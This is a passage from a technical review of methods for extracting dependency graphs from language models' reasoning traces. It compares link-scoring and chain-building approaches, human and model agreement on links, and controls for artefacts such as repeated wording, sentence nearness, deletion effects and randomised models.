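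### When the instructions supply the path

A labeller that has to find a path to the answer will find one, even when the trace contains none or the real path is much shorter than the trace suggests. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the task is to judge the claim that the ship TS *Leda* was not a Norwegian vessel, and one of the given facts is that she was a Norwegian vessel built with stabilisers. In the first four steps, the model argues, with a logical error, that she had steam turbine engines and so could have stabilisers. It then returns to the given fact in step 5 and concludes in step 6 that the claim is false, without using the first four steps.

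Instructions can forbid dead ends like this. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) has language models draw graphs of the reasoning needed to answer questions about long documents, and tells them not to leave "dangling steps". That instruction suits a graph of how a question should be answered, but on the *Leda* trace it would force the labeller to omit four steps or connect step 4 to something that doesn't use it. Dead ends are common in real traces too. Lee and colleagues find that reasoning models don't use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

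The requirement can also be part of a definition. Liu and colleagues assume that every graph of semantic support contains at least one path to the answer. A step can have several smallest sufficient sets, but the graph shows only one. If the pen trace states the 12 twice, the graph will link the subtraction to one of the two sentences, and the definition doesn't require it to be the one the model used.

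Links of this kind describe the written argument, regardless of how it was produced. Ling and colleagues took 500 logic problems that come with a proof listing the premises of each step, wrote the proofs out as numbered traces, and asked three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes to recover the links. All three did about equally well, with perfect scores on most problems, even though no language model had reasoned its way to those proofs. A good extractor can recover the links in any clear argument, which is useful for finding gaps and errors but doesn't show how a model produced the text. This may be why the rankings that Wei and colleagues got by prompting were much worse than deletion scores at predicting the model's behaviour.

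### How well people and models agree

Lee and colleagues have the most careful set of human-drawn graphs, covering 31 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Two people independently annotated each trace, deciding whether each pair of units was linked and, if so, which of 14 types the link was. The types include links between a plan and the step that carries it out, between a claim and the decision to verify it, and between a step and a later one that contradicts it.

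The annotators' agreement on the links was 0.919 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because the great majority of the 122,630 pairs have no link. Even raw agreement above 80% would therefore mean little. All four annotators co-wrote the paper, so the figure shows how consistently people can apply the scheme once they know it well, and other readers might agree less.

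Language models did much worse than a second human. The best of those tested, Gemini-3-Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.646 on links and their types. If its precision and recall were equal, about a third of its links were wrong and it missed about a third of the human ones. This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores on the logic problems, because these traces are messier than written-out proofs and a link with the wrong type counts as an error.

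The same paper reports a higher F1 of 0.869 on another 30 graphs, which its authors made by correcting a model's output instead of drawing their own. Someone editing a finished graph will probably accept some links they wouldn't have drawn and overlook some that are missing, so checks that start from the model's output are likely to be too favourable.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* avoids this for most of its check by hiding the labels. Two people and a Claude model each judged 95 pairs of steps, and the majority agreed with Llama's label on 85.3% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82). The external annotator alone agreed on 81.1%. The sample contains roughly equal numbers of most link types, which makes the rarer types easier to assess but makes the overall agreement figure a poor guide to how many links Llama misses. Of the 19 pairs that Llama had called unrelated, the majority found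 a link in three. If Llama called 1,700 of the 1,891 pairs in a 62-unit trace unrelated and erred at the same rate, it would miss about 270 links, though a rate based on 19 pairs is very uncertain.

Two models can also draw graphs of different sizes for the same question. *Beyond Context Length* compared the graphs that a Gemini model and a GPT model drew for 6,550 questions. The number of steps differed by 0.93 on average, and by two or more in 16.3% of cases. After two people compared the graphs without knowing which model drew them, the study kept only Gemini's.

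*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to turn the traces of AI research agents into graphs of hypotheses, evidence and tests. On 25 traces, humans agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. An expert had revised the prompts and labels until the model's graphs matched the expert's own reading, which may explain some of the difference.

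A graph with high agreement between readers is a dependable description of the text, but it may not describe the model. Lee and colleagues report that measured causal dependencies between steps do not reflect the structure that their annotators see. Readers can also agree on the wrong link, as they often did in the deletion experiment by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg.

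## Joining scored links into chains that people can read

All of these scoring methods fill in a dependency matrix, and a matrix of 10,296 numbers is too large for people to read. Someone has to choose which links to keep and how to join them. That choice can add a false dependency to a chain or drop a real one, even if every score is accurate.

Suppose a method gives the pen trace these scores, which are invented and run from 0 to 1:

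| | To sentence 2 | To sentence 3 | To sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sentence 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From sentence 2 | | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| From sentence 3 | | | 0.8 |

Sentence 3 ("The question says 5 are given away") doesn't use the 12 from sentence 2, yet the score between them is 0.5. Scores like this are common, because a sentence usually affects the wording of the next one. The other scores are roughly what a reader would expect.

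### Thinning out the matrix

The simplest rule is a threshold, which deletes every link below a cutoff. Any cutoff above 0.5 and up to 0.7 leaves 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 4, the arrows most readers would draw. A lower cutoff keeps the false link, and a higher one disconnects the 12 from the subtraction. We can identify this range only because we already know which arrows are right. Li and colleagues set their cutoff at a tenth of the largest score in the matrix. This adjusts for models whose scores are generally higher or lower, but in the pen matrix the cutoff would be 0.09, which deletes nothing.

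One way to turn the graph left by a threshold into a chain is to start at the answer and repeatedly follow the strongest incoming link backwards. The strongest link into sentence 4 comes from sentence 3 (0.8), the strongest into 3 comes from 2 (0.5), and the only one into 2 comes from 1. This gives 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, which is the whole trace in its original order. It includes the false link 2 → 3 because the rule gives sentence 3 a parent even though it doesn't need one. Adding a cutoff of 0.6 stops the search at sentence 3 and shortens the chain to 3 → 4, which leaves out the multiplication.

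Because neighbouring sentences affect each other so often, one can subtract a penalty from every link between neighbours. A penalty of 0.3 lowers 1 → 2 to 0.6, 2 → 3 to 0.2 and 3 → 4 to 0.5. The strongest link into sentence 4 now comes from sentence 2, so tracing back gives 1 → 2 → 4. This removes the false link 2 → 3, but it also drops sentence 3, which supplies the 5. The penalty helps more when the aim is a graph, because any cutoff above 0.2 and up to 0.5 then keeps exactly the three right arrows, a wider range than without the penalty. It does harm in traces where each line of a calculation uses the line before.

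Li and colleagues instead keep each step's strongest *outgoing* link. This gives the right graph for the pen matrix, since sentences 2 and 3 can both point to sentence 4. A step can have several parents but only one child, so the rule fails when the trace uses a result twice. If a fifth sentence checked that 7 plus 5 is 12, sentence 2 might lead to both the subtraction and the check, and the rule would drop one of those links.

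They use the rule only to make their drawings readable, and calculate their statistics from the full matrices. The rule makes a drawing look more like a chain. With six steps and random scores, 2.3 of the five arrows would join neighbouring steps on average, partly because the fifth step can only point to the sixth. But a complete chain would appear by chance only once in 120 drawings, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain the near-chains they found for written solutions in all three base models.

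### Choosing the best path

Another approach scores whole paths from the first unit to the last and picks the best. The pen trace has four such paths:

| Path | Sum of scores | Product | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1 → 2 → 4 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

The path with the false link ranks first on the sum, and the path without the 5 ranks first on the other three measures. Each extra step raises a sum of positive scores and lowers a product of scores below 1, so the length of the chain depends partly on how the scores are combined. With the neighbour penalty of 0.3, the two highest-scoring paths tie on the sum, at 1.3 each. Averages of logarithms, like those in the suppression method, are often negative. If all the scores are negative, a sum will tend to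 favour a direct jump from the first sentence to the answer.

None of these measures can produce the right graph, because it has two arrows into sentence 4 and a path has at most one arrow into any unit. However accurate the scores are, a path has to leave out at least one source of any step that combines earlier results, and those are often the steps a reader most wants to check.

The alternative is to show every parent. Liu and colleagues do this when they extract semantic support, asking DeepSeek V4 Pro to list a smallest sufficient set of earlier steps for each step, which can be any size or empty. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* also keeps the full graph, with its link types and strengths. A program then predicts the quality of the reasoning from the graph's structure, without the text, so the graph doesn't need to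 be simple enough for people to read.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), which looks for graph structure in models' activations, describes a written rationale as a projection of an underlying dependency graph. On this view, the same graph can be written with its sentences in different orders. In the pen example, sentence 3 could come first, second or third without changing what depends on what. A penalty-free method would probably find a different false link in each version, because sentence 3 would have different neighbours.

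### A chain from a drug case

In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz extracted a chain from a real trace. The work was a five-day capstone project in 2026 at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research. They used Claude 4.5 Opus to write 92 synthetic criminal cases, each with a defendant, a charge and an indictment containing ambiguous evidence. They told a reasoning model that it was assisting a judge, and it reasoned through each case before answering "guilty" or "innocent". They sampled ten traces per case and classed 18 cases as ambiguous because each verdict came up between three and seven times.

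They scored links by deleting one sentence at a time from a trace by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and measuring how much the probabilities of later tokens changed, using the average log KL divergence from *Thought Anchors*. Each sentence depended most on the one just before it. They then joined high-scoring links into chains using a threshold and a penalty on neighbours.

In case 21, the police have found 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's flat, and he is charged with intending to sell it. He says that he bought in bulk to get a discount and uses 3 to 4 grams a day. The procedure gave this chain:

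| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | The prosecution says the legal threshold is 28 grams, which Brooks exceeds |
| 17 | The main issue is whether 47 grams and the paraphernalia show intent to distribute |
| 18 | Brooks says the drug is for himself because he uses a lot |
| 19 | For the prosecution, a quantity over the threshold and the paraphernalia both suggest dealing |
| 24 | His heavy use and plausible finances might support his claim despite the amount |
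| 25 | The lack of past dealing or known customers makes the prosecution's case harder |
| 26 | The model leans towards innocent because the evidence isn't conclusive |

JeaniceK and colleagues call this a "fairly coherent, if not repetitive" line of reasoning, and it does read well. But four of its six links join neighbouring sentences, despite the penalty. One of these links goes from Brooks's argument in sentence 18 to the prosecution's in sentence 19, which doesn't follow from it. The two sentences give opposing answers to the question in sentence 17, so a reader going by content would draw two branches from 17. The chain puts them one after the other, as tracing back did with sentences 2 and 3 in the pen example.

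They also point to a long link from sentence 3 to sentence 19. The chain connects these sentences through 17 and 18, which makes it look as if those two carried the information about the threshold. A graph could show the long link separately. The link may not be meaningful, though. Sentences 3 and 19 both begin "The prosecution says" and mention "the threshold", and JeaniceK and colleagues warn that this link and several other long ones may come from the model copying repeated tokens.

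JeaniceK and colleagues then deleted sentences from the indictment instead of the trace. This mainly affected the sentences in the trace that restated the deleted fact, even when the restatement came late. They take this as a sign that the model repeats the evidence more than it transforms it, at least early in the trace. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model also drew conclusions from the facts, because later sentences could still depend on the restatements. They say that testing this would require masking the restatements as well, which they didn't have time to do.

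### The project's other measures

For resampling, JeaniceK and colleagues switched to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and ran the *Thought Anchors* procedure with 100 rollouts on the 18 ambiguous cases. Replacing some sentences hardly changed the verdicts, while replacing others shifted them by 40 to 100 percentage points. Most of the important sentences retrieved facts, whereas in mathematics the sentences that stood out expressed plans and doubts. They suggest that the model has to survey many facts to make a legal judgment but has to plan to solve a mathematical problem. Fact retrieval could also rank highly because it is common in the traces, and a common type of sentence will supply many of the top-scoring ones. Reporting the average importance of each category, as Bogdan and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

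A repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model covered only five cases with ten rollouts each. The difference between two sets of ten has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, so a 40-point difference for one sentence might be chance.

Attention correlated only weakly with resampling importance (0.23). Most attention went to recent sentences, and most of the important sentences got less than average. The sentence that gives the verdict didn't attend especially to the important sentences either, except in some examples that JeaniceK and colleagues describe as cherry-picked. They say the low correlation might reflect a real difference between attention and importance, or too little data.

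They also looked for receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found them mostly in layers 19 to 31. They say this agrees with *Thought Anchors*, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no concentration in late layers in the same model. The difference might come from the legal text.

To track the model's leaning, they inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". The leaning moved back and forth, and in some cases switched verdicts late in the trace. In case 21, a sentence summarizing the quantity and the paraphernalia pushed it sharply towards guilty. The next sentence, which gives Brooks's innocent reasons for owning a scale and bags, brought it back to neutral.

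Probes, which are small networks trained to read a particular quantity out of a larger one, could also predict the leaning from the model's activations. On cases not used in training, the best type of probe predicted the direction correctly up to 95% of the time, compared with 72% for a simple linear probe and 81% for a slightly more complex one. Some other types scored between 23% and 33%, apparently because they always predicted the same verdict. If so, always predicting the opposite verdict would score 67% to 77%, so the linear probe's 72% may mean very little. The probes show that the leaning is present in the activations, but not which earlier sentence caused it.

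JeaniceK and colleagues informally compared different measures and saw little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on each. They contrast this with "high" correlations in *Thought Anchors*, but the correlation there between resampling and attention suppression averaged only 0.20, which is low enough that one should expect little overlap. If two sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.20, a sentence in the top tenth on one measure has about a 17% chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10% if the scores were unrelated. JeaniceK and colleagues couldn't check the published correlation themselves because they had used different models for masking and resampling.

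### The links in the base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues joined the links in their base-16 case study by interpreting them, without stating a rule. Their attention-suppression matrix has local maxima (scores higher than those around them) at 12 → 43, 43 → 65, 12 → 66, 32 → 46 and 32 → 59. They describe the first three as a tentative "circuit" in which a conflict between two conclusions (20 bits and 19 bits) prompts the model to resolve it.

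A local maximum is a weak criterion by itself. The published transcript has 74 sentences, which make 2,701 pairs. If the scores were independent random numbers, about one cell in nine would be higher than its eight neighbours, giving about 300 local maxima. A real matrix is probably smoother and has fewer, but the researchers still chose among peaks, already knowing how the reasoning in the trace unfolded.

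The five links also don't form a chain. Sentences 12 and 32 each have two children, and nothing connects the two groups. In their own summary of the paper, Bogdan and Macar describe a link from the decision to recheck (12) to the discrepancy (43) "and the eventual explanation for the error" (66). These are two separate links from 12, though the wording is easy to read as one path through 43. No listed link connects the question of why the answers differ (65) to the suggested reason (66).

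The story stops at sentence 66, with the suggestion about leading zeros, which makes a first guess look like the resolution. In the full trace, the model goes back to 20 bits in sentence 68, asks "So, which is correct?" in sentence 71, and explains the leading zeros again in sentence 72.

Bogdan and colleagues outline the trace using receiver heads, which mark where new stages begin. The model sets up the conversion to decimal (sentences 13 to 19), carries it out (20 to 33), gets 19 bits from the result (34 to 41), identifies the conflict (42 to 45), and rechecks the decimal value (46 to 58) and the bit count (59 to 62). Grouping neighbouring sentences into stages shortens a trace without discarding any premises, but the stages only follow the order of the text and don't show how they depend on each other.

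Bogdan and colleagues note that many of the linked sentences also get high attention from receiver heads. Bogdan and Macar name six high-attention sentences as examples (20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64), but only 46 and 59 are among the seven sentences in the five links. Two others are next to a linked sentence, so the links and high-attention sentences match better by region of the trace than by individual sentence.

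Their public tool draws traces as graphs, with larger nodes for more important sentences and dashed lines for causal links. Pointing at a node shows what else the model wrote at that position. The scores come from resampling, so the lines represent total effects.

### Why a chain that reads well is weak evidence

Both case studies present a chain that makes sense, and a reader may take this as a sign that the method found the model's real reasoning. But the sentences come from a text that already made sense, and the chain keeps them in their original order. Most selections made that way will read fairly well. Taking every eleventh sentence of the base-16 transcript, starting from sentence 0, uses no link scores and gives this:

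- 0: The model needs to find how many bits the number has.
- 11: It would be 20 bits.
- 22: 16⁴ is 65,536.
- 33: The number is 419,430 in decimal.
- 44: There is a discrepancy.
- 55: The model adds up the terms again.
- 66: Perhaps leading zeros don't count.

This selection also contains a wrong answer, a conflict, a check and an explanation. But picking every eleventh sentence can't show which sentences the model used.

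A fair test would compare the extracted chain with many random selections of sentences, kept in their original order. In case 21, there are 26,334 ways to choose five sentences from the 22 between sentences 3 and 26. The random selections should have the same first and last sentences as the real chain and the same number of neighbouring pairs, because neighbouring sentences tend to read well together however they were chosen. Readers who don't know which selection is which would then rate them. Neither Bogdan and colleagues nor JeaniceK and colleagues report such a comparison.

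A chain might beat the random selections because of its wording. Many link scores are higher for sentences that share words, and repeated words make a passage seem connected. Sentences 3 and 19 in case 21 would look related to almost any reader, whether or not the model used one to write the other. So the comparison would show that the scores carry some information about the content, but not that the chain is faithful.

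Agreement between readers doesn't settle the question either. In the deletion quiz by Levy and colleagues, participants saw how the later sentence would change but still couldn't reliably pick the earlier sentence responsible. None of the 80 participants got more than half the questions right. They answered 37.8% correctly on traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces by Qwen3-32B, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Thinking longer didn't help, and the majority's answers were, if anything, less accurate on questions where more people agreed.

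### What graphs do for readers

People who study interfaces have tested whether graphs help readers with a different task, checking whether an answer is right. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. Many of the solutions contained a deliberately inserted error, and participants had to find the wrong step. Each person saw one of four formats:

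| Format | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The graph was 12.1 percentage points better than plain text, but like the other interactive formats, it also had a problem summary and coloured variables. Interactive text had those features without a graph and was 7.1 points better than plain text, which leaves about 5 points for the graph itself. The solutions had only four to seven steps, far fewer than a long reasoning trace.

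*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by generating the text and the graphs from the same argument maps, which GPT-5.4 wrote. The maps show premises, intermediate conclusions, supporting reasons and objections. In the experiment, 204 people answered 15 questions, saw a rationale for each and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the rationale argued for a wrong answer.

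On hard verbal puzzles, people with graphs were about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the wrong rationale than people with text, and about 18 points more likely to correct the error. The graphs had no clear benefit on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, people with graphs corrected errors about 23 points less often than people with text. Yet people were less satisfied with the graphs on verbal puzzles and more satisfied with them on visual ones, so a developer who asks users which display they like could choose the one that leads them to more mistakes.

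The graphs in both studies represent the argument as written and don't measure influence inside a model. In *Graphionale*, GPT-5.4 drew maps for answers it was given, including wrong ones chosen at random, so the maps don't record how a model arrived at those answers. Two people inspected 60 maps drawn for wrong answers and found false or invented evidence in 43% and wrong conclusions from valid evidence in 50%. Readers can use a clear map to find such errors.

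The same project interviewed ten people about what they wanted from a graph. They complained about full sentences in the nodes, unclear lines and diagrams too large to take in. One suggested three to four layers with three to five nodes in each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. Fitting a 144-sentence trace into that range would mean dropping or merging sentences until the number of units fell by at least 86%. Wang and colleagues hide detail until the user asks for it, so a second premise can stay available without appearing at first.

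A study of faithful dependency graphs would need a different task. Participants could see either the dependency graph or a random graph of the same size, then predict what the model does when a sentence or a pair of sentences is deleted. The test would need interventions that weren't used to build the graph. If the links came from single deletions, testing people on those same deletions would only show that they can read the graph.

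## Telling real links from artefacts of the method

A link score can be too high because two sentences share a phrase, because they are neighbours, or because deleting one left the model with unnatural text. It can be too low because the trace contains the same information twice. Each of these errors has a control that would expose it, and most of the controls take little compute, but the main studies of link scores ran few of them.

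### Repeated wording

Language models readily continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Induction heads, a kind of attention head, do much of this copying. If the current token occurred earlier, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues first identified these heads in 2021, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

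In the drug case, sentences 3 and 19 both begin "The prosecution says". When the model reaches "prosecution" in sentence 19, an induction head can attend to "says" in sentence 3 and raise the probability of "says". Deleting sentence 3 then lowers that probability and produces a link, even if the model didn't use the 28-gram threshold. JeaniceK and colleagues suspected induction heads here but didn't test for them.

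Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens twice in a row. The string has no meaning, so the model can predict the second copy only by copying the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Those models copied less accurately as the distance to the first copy grew, which suggests that shared wording inflates short links more than long ones. Shared wording could still explain a long link if little else connects the two sentences.

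The simplest control is to paraphrase the earlier sentence, delete the paraphrase, and measure how far the probability of the original sentence 19 falls. Sentence 3, for example, could become "Local law presumes dealing above 28 grams, and Brooks had more." The drop should persist if the link came from the threshold and shrink if it came from the opening words. The paraphrase should change the word order as well as the words, because *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B respond most strongly when the surface form of the repeated text matches.

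The opposite edit keeps the wording and changes the fact, so that "which Brooks exceeds" becomes "which Brooks doesn't reach". If the link depends on content, the word "above" in sentence 19 should become less likely, while "The prosecution says" should hardly change. (The indictment also states that 47 grams is above the threshold, so the experimenter would have to edit that too.)

Some copying reflects a real dependency. In the pen trace, hiding "So there are 12 pens" should mainly affect the "12" in "12 minus 5 is 7", because once the model has written "12 minus 5 is", it can produce the 7 without the earlier sentence. The link therefore consists almost entirely of copying the 12, which is how the model uses the earlier result. A rule that ignored every shared token would delete one of the best links in the trace. It is better to check which tokens lose probability, and to trust the link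 more if they carry a result than if they belong to a stock phrase.

A paraphrase also leaves some copying in place. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that, besides the induction heads that copy tokens, models have others that copy whole words and names by their meaning. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had the model repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Disabling the heads that copy meaning made translation and synonym tasks worse but left verbatim copying intact. A link that survives the paraphrase may therefore show only that the model restated a fact, without drawing a conclusion from it.

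In open models, an experimenter can test directly whether attention heads are just copying tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this for "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seven behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. The same opinion heads also worked when the user described the answer in words that shared no tokens with it. For a dependency graph, an experimenter could use random strings to find the token-copying heads, switch them off and recompute the links. The links that disappear probably depended on verbatim copying, though switching off heads may also damage other abilities.

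Paraphrasing every sentence of a long trace takes a lot of work. It is easier to check the whole matrix by comparing each link with other pairs of sentences that are the same distance apart and share a similar proportion of words. This can't work if the score already includes word overlap, as it does in the consensus graphs by Ling and colleagues.

### Nearness

Wei and colleagues and JeaniceK and colleagues both found that link scores are highest between neighbours. If two methods share this pattern, their matrices will correlate even when they disagree about everything else. These invented scores show how far this can go:

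| Link | Distance | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 → 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two methods rank links of the same distance in exactly opposite orders, even though the Spearman correlation between the methods is 0.71 across all links.

This shows up in a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles method B's scores among pairs at the same distance and recomputes the correlation each time. Here there are only 12 possible arrangements, and their average correlation is 0.86. The real value of 0.71 is the lowest of the 12, so the agreement comes entirely from distance. In a real matrix, neighbouring scores are often similar, and shuffling them one by one would make the test too easy to pass. Shifting the scores along each diagonal by a random amount keeps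 neighbouring scores together.

Bogdan and colleagues report no such test for their correlation of 0.20 between attention suppression and resampling. The correlation is higher for sentences fewer than five apart, and they suggest this is because nearby pairs may better reflect direct effects. Distance could also explain it, because the group mixes distances from one to four, and the scores in Wei and colleagues' matrices fall fastest over the first few steps. Computing the correlation separately at each distance would help to decide between the explanations.

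A single link can also be compared with other pairs of sentences the same distance apart. In the base-16 trace, the link 12 → 66 spans 54 sentences, and only 20 pairs in the 74 published sentences are that far apart. The link 12 → 43 has 43 pairs at its distance. If 12 → 66 had the highest score of its 20 pairs, that would be only mild evidence that the link is real, because a random link would come top one time in 20 and the researchers picked their five links from 2,701 pairs. It would also help to compare the link with others that start from sentence 12, because a long or unusual sentence may score highly with everything that follows it, in which case a high score with sentence 66 would be little evidence of a real link.

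### Unnatural inputs

Deleting a sentence removes its content, but it also brings the text on either side closer together. The Llama and Qwen models in these studies encode how far apart two tokens are, so deleting a sentence of average length (29 tokens) moves everything before it 29 tokens closer to everything after it. The remaining text can also read badly. One sentence in the drug case begins "But he explains the scale as a diet tool", and the "But" has nothing to contrast with if the previous sentence is deleted.

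Wei and colleagues also found that removing a unit can change how the tokenizer divides the surrounding text, for example when a line break merges with the token beside it. The KL score compares the model's predictions at matching tokens before and after the deletion, and the original *Thought Anchors* code often failed to match the tokens when their boundaries changed. Wei and colleagues replaced the matching step with one that locates the later unit in both versions and aligns its tokens. Without such a fix, a shift of one token could make the predictions look completely different when they had hardly changed.

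Most of these disturbances are worst right after the gap, so they inflate the links between neighbours, which are already the strongest in the matrix.

To measure how much deletion itself disturbs the trace, an experimenter can insert an irrelevant sentence of typical length, such as a remark about the weather, then delete it and record the change in every later unit. Repeating this at many positions shows how much change to expect at each distance from a deletion that removes nothing useful. If deleting the filler typically changes the next unit by 0.08, a link of 0.10 between neighbouring units is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

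This baseline matters for very small scores. On the graduate-level science questions, the average absolute score for DS-Qwen3-8B was 0.015, or a change of about 1.5% in the probability of a typical token. Deleting any sentence, even an irrelevant one, might cause a change that small. Wei and colleagues averaged absolute values, so small disturbances in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Part of the long tail they found at large distances could therefore be a disturbance that never falls to zero. They report no test with irrelevant text, and neither do Bogdan and colleagues or JeaniceK and colleagues.

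One can check whether shifted token positions affect a link's score by measuring the link twice, once by deleting the earlier step and once by suppressing attention to it, which leaves every later token in place. If the link is strong under deletion but weak under suppression, the high deletion score probably comes from the shift or from the join where the step was removed.

Another control is to fill the gap with a sentence the model wrote. The experimenter samples several sentences from the model at that point, keeps those that differ in meaning from the original, and substitutes each in turn. The link score is the average fall in the probability of the later unit. The replacements should come from the model because Macar and colleagues found that handwritten or transplanted sentences have weaker effects on its plans and decisions. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling scores also link pairs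 of sentences using the model's own replacements, but they measure total effects because the model rewrites everything after the replacement. Keeping the later text fixed would bring the test closer to measuring a direct effect.

Replacing a sentence also causes problems. If the model writes "So there are 15 pens" in place of the original and the next calculation still starts from 12, the text contradicts itself, and the later sentence may become unlikely for that reason alone. Bogdan and colleagues also found that the model usually replaced calculations with other calculations, but replaced plans with sentences of many types. The score for a calculation therefore mostly compares it with another calculation rather than with a neutral baseline. No replacement is free of such effects, so a link is more credible if it appears under deletion, suppression and replacement than if it appears under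 only one.

### Several statements of the same fact

Repetition causes the opposite error by hiding real links, as with the two sentences that each supply the 12 in the pen trace. The control is to remove every statement of the fact together. For a group of units G, the useful quantity is

excess(G) = D(G) − Σ<sub>k in G</sub> D(k),

where D is the drop in a later unit's mean log probability when the units in brackets are missing. In the pen example, the excess was 1.50 − 0.15 = 1.35. Removing several sentences also does more damage to the text than removing one, so the excess needs comparing with that of random groups of the same size, length and distance.

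Finding every statement of the result is hard. A search for the number 12 would miss "That's a dozen in all", and a search of the trace alone would miss a copy in the question. The experimenter also has to decide how much to remove. In the base-16 trace, six sentences before sentence 59 ("That seems correct") contain the figure 419,430. With all six removed, the model could still work out the figure in one step from the sums that remain. Removing those sums too would test whether the model used the whole calculation rather than whether it used the result.

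Wei and colleagues deleted some randomly chosen pairs of units, so few of the pairs would have contained a restatement. Macar and colleagues came closer to removing every statement of a fact by keeping only rollouts in which a sentence's content never returned. But their method leaves the text before the sentence unchanged, so any earlier statement of the same fact remains available.

### Where the boundaries fall

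A link that depends on where the program cut the trace isn't a finding about the model. The test is to cut the same trace in several ways, for example into sentences, at blank lines and at marker words, and see which links recur.

Repeating the analysis with different unit boundaries takes little compute with deletion and suppression, because they measure the effect at every later token. The same measurements can be averaged over the new later units, so only the earlier units need new runs, one for each unit in the new split.

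Different ways of cutting the reasoning produce different units, so links have to be mapped back to tokens before they can be compared. A link between two sentences covers every pairing of a token in one with a token in the other. It survives a second cut if the units containing most of those tokens are also linked. If both sentences fall into the same larger unit, the second cut gives no score for a link between them, and the link should count as untested.

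Links between sentences are more likely to survive by chance when the text is regrouped into large units. Suppose a program groups 60 sentences into 20 paragraphs of three and keeps the strongest 38 of the 190 possible links between paragraphs, or 20%. The sentence graph has 50 links, of which 12 lie inside a paragraph and 38 join sentences in different paragraphs. A link of the second kind survives if its two paragraphs are also linked. If 8 of those 38 survive, that is 21%, about what one would expect if the links were random. If 30 survive, they depend little on how the text was divided. Because links in both graphs tend to join nearby units, the fair comparison is again with random links at the same distances.

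The need is clearest when units vary in size within a single trace. Wei and colleagues' limit of 100 units turns a trace with 140 pieces into 60 units of one piece and 40 of two, and the larger units could seem influential because of their length. Wei and colleagues divided traces by one method throughout, and Bogdan and colleagues and JeaniceK and colleagues used only sentences, so none of them can show how many links would remain if the traces were divided differently.

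### Randomised models

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's trained weights with random values and drew the maps again. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, a map that doesn't change can't be explaining the model. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which should change the maps too. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed the test with random weights. Passing both tests doesn't show that a method is informative.

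The same reasoning applies to dependency graphs. The test is to run the same trace through a randomised copy of the model and recompute the scores. If the same links still score highest, they reflect the text or the architecture rather than what the model learned. Graphs that a second language model draws from the text fail automatically, because randomising the model that wrote the trace can't change them. The test doesn't suit resampling, since a randomised model writes only nonsense.

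Randomisation tests differ in how much of the model they randomise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three feed-forward layers of an image network, and noted that later work had found important shortcomings in tests that randomise layers starting from the output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used several kinds of randomised model, some of which kept the trained embeddings. Building a dependency graph from a model of that kind would show whether shared words alone can produce links.

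The latter paper also shows that a method can produce output that people understand from a network that has learned nothing. It examined language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using a tool to break their activations into features and another model to describe each feature in words. A standard score for how well the descriptions fit was similar for trained and randomised models.

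The comparison should focus on the strongest links. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is high for any two sets of positive scores with the same general shape. Methods A and B in the table above have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though they rank the links in opposite orders at every distance. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real example from image classification. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

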